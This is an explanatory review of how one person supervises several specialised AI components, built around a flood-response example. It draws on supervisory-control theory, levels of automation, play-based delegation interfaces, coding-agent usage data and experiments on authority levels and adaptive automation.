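# Human Supervision of Multiple Specialised AI Components: Roles, Interfaces, and Effects on Engagement and Skill

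## What it means to supervise several AI components

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors progress and intervenes when necessary, while automation does the moment-to-moment work. Engineers have studied it in aircraft, power stations and remotely operated robots. The idea now also covers a person who oversees several AI components at once, each a subsystem that does one bounded kind of task. This person decides what the components should achieve, which goals come first, and how much each component may do without approval, but does not steer any of them directly.

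Roethlisberger and Dickson used the term in 1934, before computers, for the division of functions among human workers in a production team, according to the US National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*. The engineer Thomas Sheridan applied it to machines and kept the comparison with human staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a supervisor of people as giving general directives, which the staff translate into detailed actions before condensing the results into a summary. The more intelligent the staff, the less the supervisor needs to get involved.

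Sheridan and Hennessy define supervision in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by sensing the effects of its own actions and correcting them, with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. In the broad sense, the computer only has to condense data into a display or expand a short command into detailed actions, and it needs no feedback of its own. The two can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and does everything through the computer. But they require different kinds of monitoring, because a component without feedback will carry on in the same way after its action has failed.

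### A flood-response coordinator

Suppose a river has flooded a town, and one coordinator in the operations centre oversees four AI components. One plans routes for drones, and another searches the drones' footage for stranded people. A third assigns boats, water and medicine, and a fourth drafts warnings to residents and updates for rescue crews.

| Component | What it settles by itself | What the coordinator decides |
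|---|---|---|
| Drone-route planner | Flight paths, altitude, when a drone turns back to recharge | Which districts to search first, and which airspace is off limits |
| Image detector | Which shapes in the footage are probably people, and how probable that is | How probable a detection must be before a boat goes out |
| Supply allocator | Which boat carries which load to which shelter | How to rank medicine, water and rescue against each other, and how much to hold in reserve |
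| Message drafter | Wording, length and translation | Which messages may go out unread, and which need a person's approval |

The coordinator keeps the decisions that weigh one group's needs against another's, or that someone will have to answer for afterwards. The components make the decisions that are too numerous or too fast for one person. Parts of this arrangement have a precedent. The National Academies note that after a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with search dogs and drones, and people had to process the drones' output by hand after the flights. The image detector in the example would take over much of that processing.

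Supervising four components, unlike supervising one, means watching how they affect each other. Sheridan and Hennessy list the number of subsystems and the coupling between them among the sources of complexity in supervisory control. Here the coupling is tight, because the detector can find people only where the planner sends the drones, and the allocator sends boats only where the detector has found people. If strong wind leads the planner to skip a district, the detector will report nobody there and the allocator will move the boats elsewhere. The coordinator must then notice that a district full of people has dropped out of the operation, even though each component has done its own task correctly.

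An extra layer can sit between the supervisor and the components. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish the computer that exchanges information with the supervisor from the lower-level controllers that carry out tasks, and one such computer may serve many controllers. An AI agent can now fill this middle position as a coordinating agent, which divides work among the components and checks it.

### The five functions of a supervisor

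Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions. Planning means working out what to do and setting subgoals, such as searching the riverside district before dark. Instructing means turning the plan into something the components can execute, such as a ranking of districts. A delegation interface lets the person do this by stating goals, plans or limits. Monitoring means watching whether the work goes as intended and making small adjustments, such as accepting less certain detections when rain blurs the footage. Intervening means interrupting the automatic process to stop one task and start another, or to take over by hand. Learning means using the experience to plan better.

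These functions form loops that run at different speeds. While monitoring, the supervisor makes adjustments within moments. Giving new instructions after an intervention takes longer, and the supervisor applies lessons to the next plan only at long intervals.

Later versions of the list vary slightly. Sheridan, writing for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), counts six functions because he separates diagnosing a problem from the intervention that follows. That separation is useful with several components, as in the case of the skipped district, where the odd behaviour appears in the supply allocator but its cause is in the route planner. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how software developers supervise AI coding agents, keeps five functions and calls the second one teaching. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which presents an interface for running several coding agents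 side by side, groups planning and teaching under coordination, and combines intervention with monitoring. Six of its participants compared their own work to managing people. The comparison is limited because managing people also involves relationships, mutual accountability and professional development, and it is unclear what would replace these with agents.

A coordinator who directly controls a drone with a joystick attends to it continuously and can fly only one. Sheridan and Hennessy, by contrast, describe a supervisor's behaviour as more intermittent than continuous, and as involving more thinking than perceiving and moving.

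A supervisor in Sheridan's sense grants components authority in advance, within limits, and chooses when to check on them. Approving every action is easy to confuse with this, because the machine does the work in both cases. But when every action needs approval, the component proposes a step and waits, so the person works at the component's pace and judges steps one by one, often without seeing where they lead. With four components, the person has four queues of requests to handle.

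Usage records from an AI coding agent show a similar division of labour in practice. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction set off around ten actions on average, with about 12 in sessions where the person seemed expert in the subject and about five where the person seemed a novice. The percentages are approximate because a model attributed the decisions from transcripts. They also describe the split between a person and Claude within a session, which is simpler than supervising four different components.

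An earlier Anthropic study, reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, suggests that people move towards supervision as they gain experience. Experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often.

A person who has formal authority over a decision may still lack control over it. The National Academies cite five conditions for control from Boardman and Butcher, who worked on the question for NATO. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time to do so, a sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A flood coordinator who has the authority to stop a boat but only three seconds to do so does not meet the time condition.

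### Levels and stages of automation

Between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to a machine lie many intermediate arrangements. Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten of them in 1978 as levels of automation, and Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce the scale. Applied to the supply allocator, it looks like this:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
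| 1 | The coordinator works out the whole allocation and hands it over for execution |
| 2 | The allocator helps by listing the options |
| 3 | The allocator helps to list options and suggests one |
| 4 | The allocator selects an option, which the coordinator may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The allocator selects an option and carries it out if the coordinator approves |
| 6 | The allocator selects an option and leaves the coordinator plenty of time to stop it |
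| 7 | The allocator does the whole job and reports afterwards |
| 8 | The allocator does the whole job and reports only on request |
| 9 | The allocator does the whole job and determines what to report |
| 10 | The allocator determines whether to act at all, and whether to report it |

At level 5, the supervisor approves each action. Levels 6 and 7 are closer to what a supervisor of several components usually wants, because the work goes ahead without waiting for approval and the supervisor still hears about it.

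The scale is popular, but Tsamados and colleagues point out that it lacks proper guidance on which level suits which context, and they cite critics who found little empirical validation for it. Sheridan himself later described it as a rudimentary, qualitative idea that he had never meant as a design guideline. It works well enough as a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't establish how much authority the allocator should have.

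A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The route planner mostly automates acquisition, since it determines what the cameras see. The image detector automates analysis, and the supply allocator automates decision selection. The message drafter automates implementation only if it may send messages itself. The coordinator can therefore let the detector analyse footage without human help and without letting it dispatch a boat.

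### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the mental demand that a task places on a person. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, by performance on a second task, or by bodily signals such as heart rate. Workload differs from visible activity. A coordinator who clicks nothing for ten minutes while trying to work out why two components disagree may be under a much heavier load than one who approves forty routine messages.

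Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is going on. The most common account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates with pilots and control-room operators. Perception means detecting the relevant facts, as when a pilot reads altitude and heading. Comprehension means combining those facts to understand what is happening, and projection means anticipating how things will develop. Each level depends on the ones below it. The flood coordinator may perceive that a drone has turned back, comprehend that the eastern district now has no coverage, and project that nobody will find the people there before nightfall. A display that shows every drone's position supports perception, but it may do little for comprehension and projection, the levels at which the coordinator would notice the skipped district.

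### Bainbridge's argument

Many of the worries about the supervisor's role go back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot, along with the duty to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had less practice. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to retrieve. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks an up-to-date sense of its state; manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to build one up. People cannot solve these problems by watching more carefully, because vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to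 a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. By the same reasoning, operators who deal with frequent alarms keep in practice through their normal work. Bainbridge drew on studies of process plants and cockpits but did not test the argument as a whole. Applied to the flood, it predicts that a coordinator who has not searched aerial footage for a year will have to do so when the detector fails.

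### General models with narrow assignments

An autopilot is a narrow system, but most AI agents of 2026 are general models given a narrow task, so "narrow" often describes the task and not the system. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, examined 30 agent products and found that nearly all rely on three families of general models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. The sample leans towards general models by design, because the entry criteria, set out in the index's *Further Details*, excluded products for a single domain. The index therefore gives no count of purpose-built systems, and the image detector in the flood example could well be one.

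The difference matters to a supervisor because only instructions and permissions prevent a general model assigned to plan routes from writing a public warning, which a purpose-built route planner cannot do. Running the allocator and a coordinating agent that checks its work on the same model also makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears, because both may make the same mistake.

Tsamados and colleagues go further and argue that supervisory control fits such models badly, because people steer them with almost any kind of prompt during operation, providers keep updating them, and their behaviour is hard to predict. They argue that a fixed division of tasks between person and machine cannot keep up, and that control should come from collaboration between the two, as in a team. The National Academies review also favours the team metaphor, although it reports general agreement in the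 field that the human should be in charge. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the metaphor because it may lead users to expect abilities the software lacks. The dispute matters less to the flood coordinator than the labels suggest, because under either name someone has to set priorities, watch and step in. The objection from Tsamados and colleagues applies more strongly to the idea that a supervisor can instruct a component once and then only monitor it.

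### Where the evidence comes from

Research on unmanned vehicles and control rooms is the oldest source of evidence on how well people do this work. As in the flood example, one person divides attention among several automated units under time pressure. However, the automation mostly has fixed functions, and the units are often copies of one another, whereas the coordinator has four different kinds. Much of this research also uses simulators or simplified tasks. Sheridan and Hennessy warned early on that small laboratory studies risk missing critical conditions, and they considered experienced participants essential.

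The studies with the most similar technology look at people running several AI agents at once, a practice that spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Most of them observe software developers, who can usually let work wait and can often undo mistakes. Delays can do more harm in other settings, where a stalled supply allocator may leave a shelter without medicine. The research is also very new. *ParallelPilot*, for example, leaves open whether training in human management practices makes people better at supervising agents.

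Experiments with a single AI aid, such as an image classifier that helps a doctor read scans, most directly test how a person's checking and skill change when AI does part of the work. They don't test what happens when several components compete for the supervisor's attention. A finding that people check one aid too little gives reason to expect the same with four, but the effect could be larger or smaller. Four components leave less time to check each one, but together they fail more often, which gives the supervisor more practice with failures.

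## Directing components through goals, plays and priorities

When a flood coordinator wants the riverside district searched before dark, software works out the flight paths, detection settings, boat loads and messages. The coordinator first states what should happen, as a goal, a plan, a limit or a ranking of values. A planner expands the statement into subtasks and checks whether they are feasible together. The planner or the coordinator then assigns each subtask to a component. The coordinator inspects the resulting plan, changes whatever looks wrong and releases it, and can inspect and change it again during the work.

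Much of this scheme comes from research on military drones. In *Delegation Architectures*, a paper from the mid-2000s, Miller starts, as Sheridan does, from a comparison with human staff. Delegation requires a shared language for tasks, goals and constraints, and a supervisor who knows what the subordinate can do and gives more detailed instructions where its ability is in doubt. Miller distinguishes five forms of instruction, shown here with examples from the flood.

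| Form | Example | What the component must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Search every district by 18:00 | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible |
| Plan | Search Riverside, then Mill Lane, then the old town | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible |
| Limit | Keep drones 500 metres from the hospital helipad | Avoid the forbidden action or state, or report that this is impossible |
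| Stipulation | Include a pass over the school | Work the required action or state into the plan, or report that this is impossible |
| Policy | Count a rescue as worth twice a medicine delivery | Get the most value under this ranking |

A planner with a goal can adapt when conditions change. If strong wind makes the flight to Riverside so slow that the batteries will not last for the other districts, it may change the order, whereas a planner with a fixed plan still has to fly to Riverside first. In practice a supervisor combines these forms of direction, for example by giving a goal with two limits and a ranking.

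### How a play becomes a plan

Stating all this from scratch takes time, so frequent combinations can be stored as plays, which are named, adjustable templates for coordinated action by several components. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach calls a rehearsed move by name and the players fill in the details. Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman developed it into a general design in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007). It depends on a hierarchical task model that the supervisor and the automation share. Each task in the model breaks down into smaller tasks, so the supervisor can hand over a whole mission or specify a single step.

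An early prototype of their system, Playbook, planned missions for unmanned combat aircraft. As Miller describes it, the user starts by choosing a mission type such as "Airfield Denial". The task model already contains the usual phases, which are a flight in, an attack, a flight out and perhaps an operation against air defences. The user has to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The user can then press a button to have the planner complete the plan, or open any phase and specify more. The flight in, for example, can be in formation or dispersed, and consists of a take-off followed by one or more legs to a location. The user can specify details down to the manoeuvres that the aircraft's control software performs.

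The planner limits the menus to currently feasible options and reports when no workable plan exists, for instance because the targets lie beyond the aircraft's fuel range. A separate program makes momentary adjustments once the aircraft are flying. A user could produce a viable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

The prototype implemented only part of the design. It accepted plans and stipulations, but goals and limits remained possible extensions. Users could not add new mission types, and they could plan before a flight but not make changes during one. Miller acknowledged that the work was still a proof of concept and had not been rigorously tested to see whether it improved people's performance. He also warned that delegation can create more work than it saves, as it can with a badly trained subordinate.

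### The trade-off behind delegation

Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off between the supervisor's workload, the system's unpredictability and its competence, which is the ability of person and machines together to do what the situation calls for. For a given level of competence, a supervisor who wants less work has to accept being less able to foresee what the automation will do. For example, a coordinator who sets every waypoint knows where the drones will go but has no time for anything else. Pressing a single button instead saves that time, but a drone may then go somewhere the coordinator did not expect.

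Better design can reduce both workload and unpredictability. A rehearsed play takes a few clicks to call, and because the coordinator has seen it before, its results are less surprising than those of a planner that makes a new plan each time. But some unpredictability remains. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation usually cannot save people mental effort if they must know everything it is doing and why. He proposes that the act of delegation should determine what the automation communicates. A coordinator who has asked for Riverside to be searched before dark needs to be told that the search will finish late, but not that a drone has changed its battery.

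The trade-off between workload and unpredictability is a way of thinking about design. Workload has established measures, but unpredictability has no agreed unit, so nobody can calculate how much one rises when the other falls.

### A play for the flood

A play called "Search and reach" could direct all four components in the flood example. The coordinator calls it, marks an area on the map, and accepts or changes these settings:

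- Search order: Riverside, Mill Lane, old town, all by 18:00.
- Limits: no drones within 500 metres of the hospital helipad, and one boat always in reserve.
- Detection threshold: a sighting counts as a possible rescue if the detector gives it a probability of at least 50%.
- Stipulation: a drone flies ahead of each boat to look for debris.
- Messages: updates to crews go out unread, and warnings to residents wait for approval.
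- Priority weights, from 0 to 10: rescue 10, medicine 5, water 2.

The supply allocator uses the weights to compare possible trips. It estimates how much each trip contributes to each purpose on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each contribution by that purpose's weight, and adds up the results. For a rescue, the contribution in this example is the probability that someone is there. Suppose two boats are free, not counting the reserve, and there are three possible trips.

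| Trip | Contribution | Score with medicine at 5 | Score with medicine at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, probable people on a roof | Rescue 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Mill Lane, less certain sighting | Rescue 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| School shelter, insulin and drinking water | Medicine 0.9, water 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

With medicine at 5, the boats go to Riverside and Mill Lane. If the coordinator raises it to 6, the second boat goes to the school instead. The drone that would have flown ahead of the boat to Mill Lane flies towards the school, so the detector receives no new footage of Mill Lane and the probability there stays at 60%. The message drafter notifies the shelter's nurse that insulin is coming and no longer prepares an update for a crew heading to Mill Lane.

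Any weight from 0 to 5 sends the boats to the same two places, and the plan changes abruptly at about 5.6, where the school overtakes Mill Lane. The coordinator therefore learns more from a preview of the trips that will change than from the number alone. A weight also cannot guarantee an absolute priority, because a large enough need for medicine and water can outweigh an uncertain sighting. If no shelter should receive supplies while a possible rescue is waiting, the coordinator has to set that as a limit.

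A real system for battlefield communications used a similar approach to allocate bandwidth. In the design Miller describes, commanders assigned values in advance to different kinds of data request, and a network manager used those values to divide the bandwidth. Requests for weather information might be worth 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if they came from a reconnaissance task and involved a particular satellite and division. The software went through the commander's rules in order and applied the first one that matched, so a general rule placed above a specific exception would prevent the exception from ever taking effect.

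### Experiments with plays

The first experimental evidence came from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), participants supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of equal size. Depending on the experiment, they could steer robots by setting waypoints, call automated plays, or do both.

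In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. The delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions. In the second, participants performed better when they could use both plays and manual control, but they reported a slightly higher workload. Both results support letting supervisors choose how detailed their instructions are, since plays save time but manual control helps when no play fits.

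The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes more fully. They differed in how abstract a command could be, from a waypoint, to a play such as patrolling the border, to a "superplay" for a group. They also differed in whether a command went to one robot, all of them or a group that the participant selected. The most flexible interface let participants choose both the level of abstraction and the recipients. Participants did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when they had four robots, but not when they had eight.

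A likely reason is that choosing takes effort too. Someone using the most flexible interface has to choose a type of command and then the robots to receive it, and has less time for this with eight robots than with four. Participants did report a higher workload with eight robots, but they reported a lower workload when they had plays than when they could only set waypoints.

Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of the operator, running a simulated minute of play 1,000 times for each interface and team size. The simulated workload followed a similar pattern to the participants' ratings, including a high value for the most flexible interface with eight robots. But Furukawa had built into the model the assumptions that more options lengthen decisions and that operators have to intervene more often with eight robots. Furukawa also improved the fit for two interfaces by changing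 an assumption afterwards. The simulation therefore shows that the explanation is coherent, but is not independent evidence that it is right.

Later research moved from games towards realistic missions. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reviews an interface by Gloria Calhoun's group that let pilots switch between four modes of control during a mission, from manual flying to high-level plays. The approach looked promising, but participants wanted to combine several modes within a single task. For the flood coordinator, that would mean leaving a search to the planner while drawing one drone's path by hand.

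Flexibility can also cause confusion. In another experiment that Porat and colleagues describe, one function assigned sensor tasks to vehicles and another planned the vehicles' routes. People performed better on both when the two functions had the same level of automation, apparently because they could more easily keep track of what the system was doing. This qualifies the advice to choose a level of automation separately for each stage of the work. When two components are as closely linked as the route planner and the supply allocator, giving one much more freedom than the other may worsen people's performance.

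The US Air Force Research Laboratory built play-calling into a full control station called IMPACT, in which one operator directs a dozen simulated air, ground and surface vehicles that protect a military base. The operator picks a play and a place, the software proposes a vehicle and a route, and the operator accepts or edits the proposal. Researchers have also used IMPACT to test how much of the planner's reasoning an operator should see. A NATO research group, HFM-170, brought together demonstration systems from several countries for supervising multiple unmanned vehicles. Such systems can show that a design works in operation, but they provide little evidence about whether a simpler interface would have worked as well unless they are tested with a comparison like the one in RoboFlag.

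Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Mary Cummings's group in which an automated planner for a mixed group of vehicles proposed new plans at three different rates. Rapid replanning could raise the operators' workload and worsen the performance of the whole system. In the flood, an allocator that reassigned the boats whenever a detection probability changed would keep sending the coordinator back to the inspection step.

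### From single drones to teams

A supervisor can also command at a higher level by grouping drones into a team and instructing it as a unit. Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020) observed this in a simulated wildfire search, reported in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*. Their main aim was to measure workload from brain activity and eye movements. Only five people took part, all aerospace students, and each had about two hours of training before a mission of three ten-minute phases.

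Participants began with three drones and received more in each phase, ending with more than six. They had to find fires, cover as much of the area as possible, and manage fuel, navigation and communications. They could control drones one by one or assign them to teams, each responsible for a part of the map. The software then helped with search areas, flight paths and allocating drones.

In the first phase, participants preferred to manage each drone individually. Most switched to managing teams as the number of drones rose. Those who didn't switch said the automation was not transparent or reliable enough to trust. Planke and colleagues observed that participants tended to keep a better overview when they managed teams. But the researchers did not assign people to one method or the other, so those who chose teams may have been the ones who were coping better. Although most participants switched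 to teams, average workload ratings rose from 2.9 in the first phase to 7.8 in the last, and situation awareness ratings fell from 9.6 to 4.

Even when managing teams, participants still had to control individual drones to fix a technical problem, give a new task, or point a sensor at a fire. Sometimes they failed to step in when a drone needed them because they were busy with another task, overlooked the drone among everything else that was pending, or assumed that the automation would resolve the problem. A coordinator who has assigned a whole district to a team of drones could likewise assume that the automation will deal with a drone that has stopped sending pictures.

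### Who plans and who executes in coding sessions

Drone experiments impose a division of labour through the interface, whereas users of a general AI agent can negotiate their own. Anthropic analysed roughly 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people and found that users kept most of the planning and left most of the execution to Claude. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. As in the drone research, people who delegated at a higher level got more work from each command. The figures do not measure how often that work surprised them.

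Anthropic also used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task at hand, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. Job titles did not count, so an accountant who has never used Python rates as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

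Sessions by people with more expertise succeeded more often, even after Anthropic adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work, the subject, the month and the user's broad occupation. Under the strictest measure, which required concrete evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still met this standard. Novices abandoned 19% of such sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

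Most of the benefit came from moving beyond the novice level. This is encouraging for someone who directs several components, because nobody can be an expert in drone routes, image analysis, logistics and public warnings at once. But a coordinator who understands logistics well may still be a novice in image analysis, and so less able to recover when the detector fails.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than a background in software. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations met the strict standard 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic suggests that managers' skills may carry over to directing agents. It also suggests that managers may just be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

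The true link between expertise and success is probably weaker than the measured one. The model rated both from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Some of the signals of expertise, such as precise directions and sensible checks, are also features of good delegation. People who give clear instructions may get better results even in subjects they know little about.

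### Where delegation breaks down

A supervisor may leave a requirement out of an instruction because it seems too obvious to state. If the goal is to search every district by 18:00, the route planner can meet it with a high, fast route that covers the whole map but leaves people too small for the detector to find. Miller's definition allows this route, because a goal leaves the means open. The coordinator can add a maximum altitude, but only after thinking of the problem.

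A policy covers more unforeseen cases than a list of limits because it ranks outcomes instead of prescribing steps. Miller considered a version that awards a partly satisfactory result part of the request's value, depending on qualities such as accuracy or resolution. In the flood, the planner would then score lower for blurred footage than for sharp footage. But components following a policy act only on the values that someone has put into it. If nothing in it rewards keeping families together, the allocator will split them between shelters whenever that saves a trip.

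Sometimes no play fits, such as when a chemical plant starts leaking into the floodwater. "Search and reach" has no step for contamination, and its debris check will send boats through the spill if the channel looks clear. The coordinator can stop the play and direct the boats in detail, and the second RoboFlag experiment supports keeping that option. But the coordinator is busiest at such moments, and participants in the wildfire study sometimes missed the need to take over even without such an emergency.

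A general AI agent in the coordinating role could accept a new instruction about the leak in ordinary language and improvise a plan. This removes the need for a matching template, but it also removes a safeguard. Playbook's planner could detect infeasible plans because it worked from an explicit model of tasks and constraints. A language model may produce a plausible plan that ignores the fuel range, and the coordinator has to check it in a situation nobody has rehearsed.

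Plays can also hide conflicts between the components they coordinate. After the change of weight in the flood example, Mill Lane gets no boat because its sighting is only 60% certain, and the sighting stays at 60% because no drone returns to check. Each component is following its instructions, and a display that showed only the state of the play would show everything running normally. The coordinator would have to open the play and compare two components' work to discover that one district was stuck.

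Combining the priorities of several people can conceal a conflict in the same way. In Miller's communications design, a request could fall under the policies of two commanders at different levels, and the software resolved the difference with a ceiling, a floor or an average. Suppose a health officer rates a medicine delivery at 0.9 and the head of rescue rates it at 0.3. The average is 0.6, the same value the allocator would use if both had considered the delivery moderately important. The boats can go out without delay, but nobody will notice the disagreement unless the coordinator also sees the two original ratings.

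## Deciding which components to deploy and how much authority to give them

Before calling a play, the coordinator has to decide which components to use and what each may do without approval. That decision depends on how reliable a component is on the task, how much harm its errors could cause, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how it affects the other components.

Reliability depends on the operating conditions as well as on the component. A detector that works well over a sunny beach may do badly over brown water in the rain. Tsamados and colleagues discuss a proposal by Siebert's group to specify in advance the conditions in which a system may operate, and to call in a person when they no longer hold. They object that complex environments contain too many unknowns for a complete list. The flood coordinator could still use an incomplete list covering rain, darkness and flying height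 to decide when to stop relying on the detector's usual error rates.

Reversibility matters because it limits the harm an error can do. A drone that flies to the wrong street can turn round, but nobody can recall a false evacuation order after thousands of people have read it. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a paper on power-grid control, cites research by Onnasch and colleagues in which automation errors had the most severe consequences at the highest levels of automation.

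### A worked example: the image detector

All the numbers in this example are invented. In the last hour before dark, the drones deliver 1,000 images, of which 20 show stranded people, a different group in each. The detector flags 18 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 empty images, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Because empty images are so much more common, only 18 of its 67 alarms (27%) are real.

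Missing a group loses 100 points, an unnecessary boat trip loses 10, and each minute the coordinator spends on images loses 2 because the other components go unwatched. Checking an image takes nine seconds, so a coordinator without the detector checks 400 images in the hour and, on a generous assumption, finds all eight groups in them. A coordinator who checks the detector's alarms rejects 45 of the 49 false ones, but also one real one.

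| Arrangement | Groups missed | Unnecessary trips | Minutes of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator searches without the detector | 12 | 0 | 60 | 1,320 |
| Detector raises alarms, coordinator approves each boat | 3 | 4 | 10 | 360 |
| Detector's alarms send boats automatically | 2 | 49 | 0 | 690 |

Requiring approval gives the lower total penalty here, but the result depends on what an alarm triggers. Automatic action does better once the penalty for an unnecessary trip falls below about 2.7 points. Suppose an alarm sends a drone back for a second look, at a penalty of 1 point, instead of sending a boat. The total penalty is then 249 points if the detector acts alone and 324 with approval, not counting any boats sent afterwards. The coordinator can therefore reasonably let the detector redirect drones by itself while keeping control of the boats.

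The table probably makes automatic dispatch look better than it is, because it treats each trip separately. With only two boats free, 67 trips would form a long queue in which real rescues wait behind false alarms, and the detector's errors would then cause problems for the supply allocator.

Approval has a weakness too, because the coordinator sees only the images that the detector flags. If heavy rain reduces the detector's finds from 18 of the 20 groups to 10, the ten missed groups alone mean a loss of 1,000 points, however carefully the coordinator checks the flagged images. To notice the drop, someone would also have to check a sample of the unflagged images.

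### An experiment with four levels of authority

The example also assumes that the coordinator examines each alarm. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested how people behave when four simulated drones have more or less authority. Their 41 participants each completed four five-minute missions, one at each level of authority. They had to classify soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. The drones flew themselves and were about 92% reliable at both finding and classifying soldiers.

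In the manual condition, the drones found soldiers and the participant classified them. In the advice condition, the drones also suggested a classification, which the participant still had to enter. In the consent condition, the drones preselected the classification and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drones classified and filed everything, and the participant could correct the entries afterwards. The veto condition matches level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the drones filed entries without waiting for an objection.

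| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The consent and veto conditions produced higher accuracy and lower workload and distress than the manual and advice conditions, and did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures. Advice hardly helped, apparently because participants still had to study and classify every picture. The wording may also have contributed, since a drone in the advice condition "thinks" a soldier is an enemy, whereas in the consent condition it has "marked" one.

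Consent and veto produced similar accuracy, but people dealt with errors differently under each. Under veto, participants left the most wrong classifications uncorrected and found fewer of the soldiers the drones had missed, even compared with the manual condition. Rebensky and colleagues suspect complacency and recommend consent for this kind of task. The results for wrong routes point the same way, but there were too few wrong routes to rank the conditions reliably.

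Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the levels. The researchers had excluded six people with extreme scores on the trust measures, so the experiment provides little evidence about people whose trust in automation is unusually high or low. More than half of the participants had never flown a drone, and training took only about 15 minutes. All four drones were equally reliable overall, whereas the flood coordinator has to decide whether one component deserves more authority than another.

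### Who changes the level of authority

A level of automation that suits a quiet period may not suit an urgent one. In adaptable automation the person changes the level, and in adaptive automation the system does. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes arrangements in which the person and computer share the decision by suggesting changes and approving each other's suggestions.

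An adaptive system needs a trigger. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists five kinds: critical events, the operator's performance, bodily signals, a model of the operator, and combinations of these. In the flood, a dam alarm would be a critical event. Designers have to foresee such events, which don't show whether the coordinator is struggling. Measuring the coordinator's performance or heart rate avoids this problem, but the system then has to infer the coordinator's state from imperfect signals.

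Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger for automation in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants supervised an aircraft and a ground vehicle, answered radio messages, and watched a map for icons that changed position. They worked without automation, with automatic target recognition throughout, or with an adaptive system that switched on target recognition only if they were missing too many changes on the map. Both kinds of automation improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload. The adaptive system improved change detection and reduced workload more than constant target recognition did.

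That result favours adaptive over fixed automation, but the experiment did not let operators choose the level themselves. The benefit might also come from the change itself, if a new level makes people pay attention again. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, examined this by changing the level according to performance for one group and elapsed time for another. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, but the performance-based group had significantly more changes, so the comparison was uneven. The researchers recommended a follow-up with a yoked design, in which each participant in one group gets the same changes as a partner in the other.

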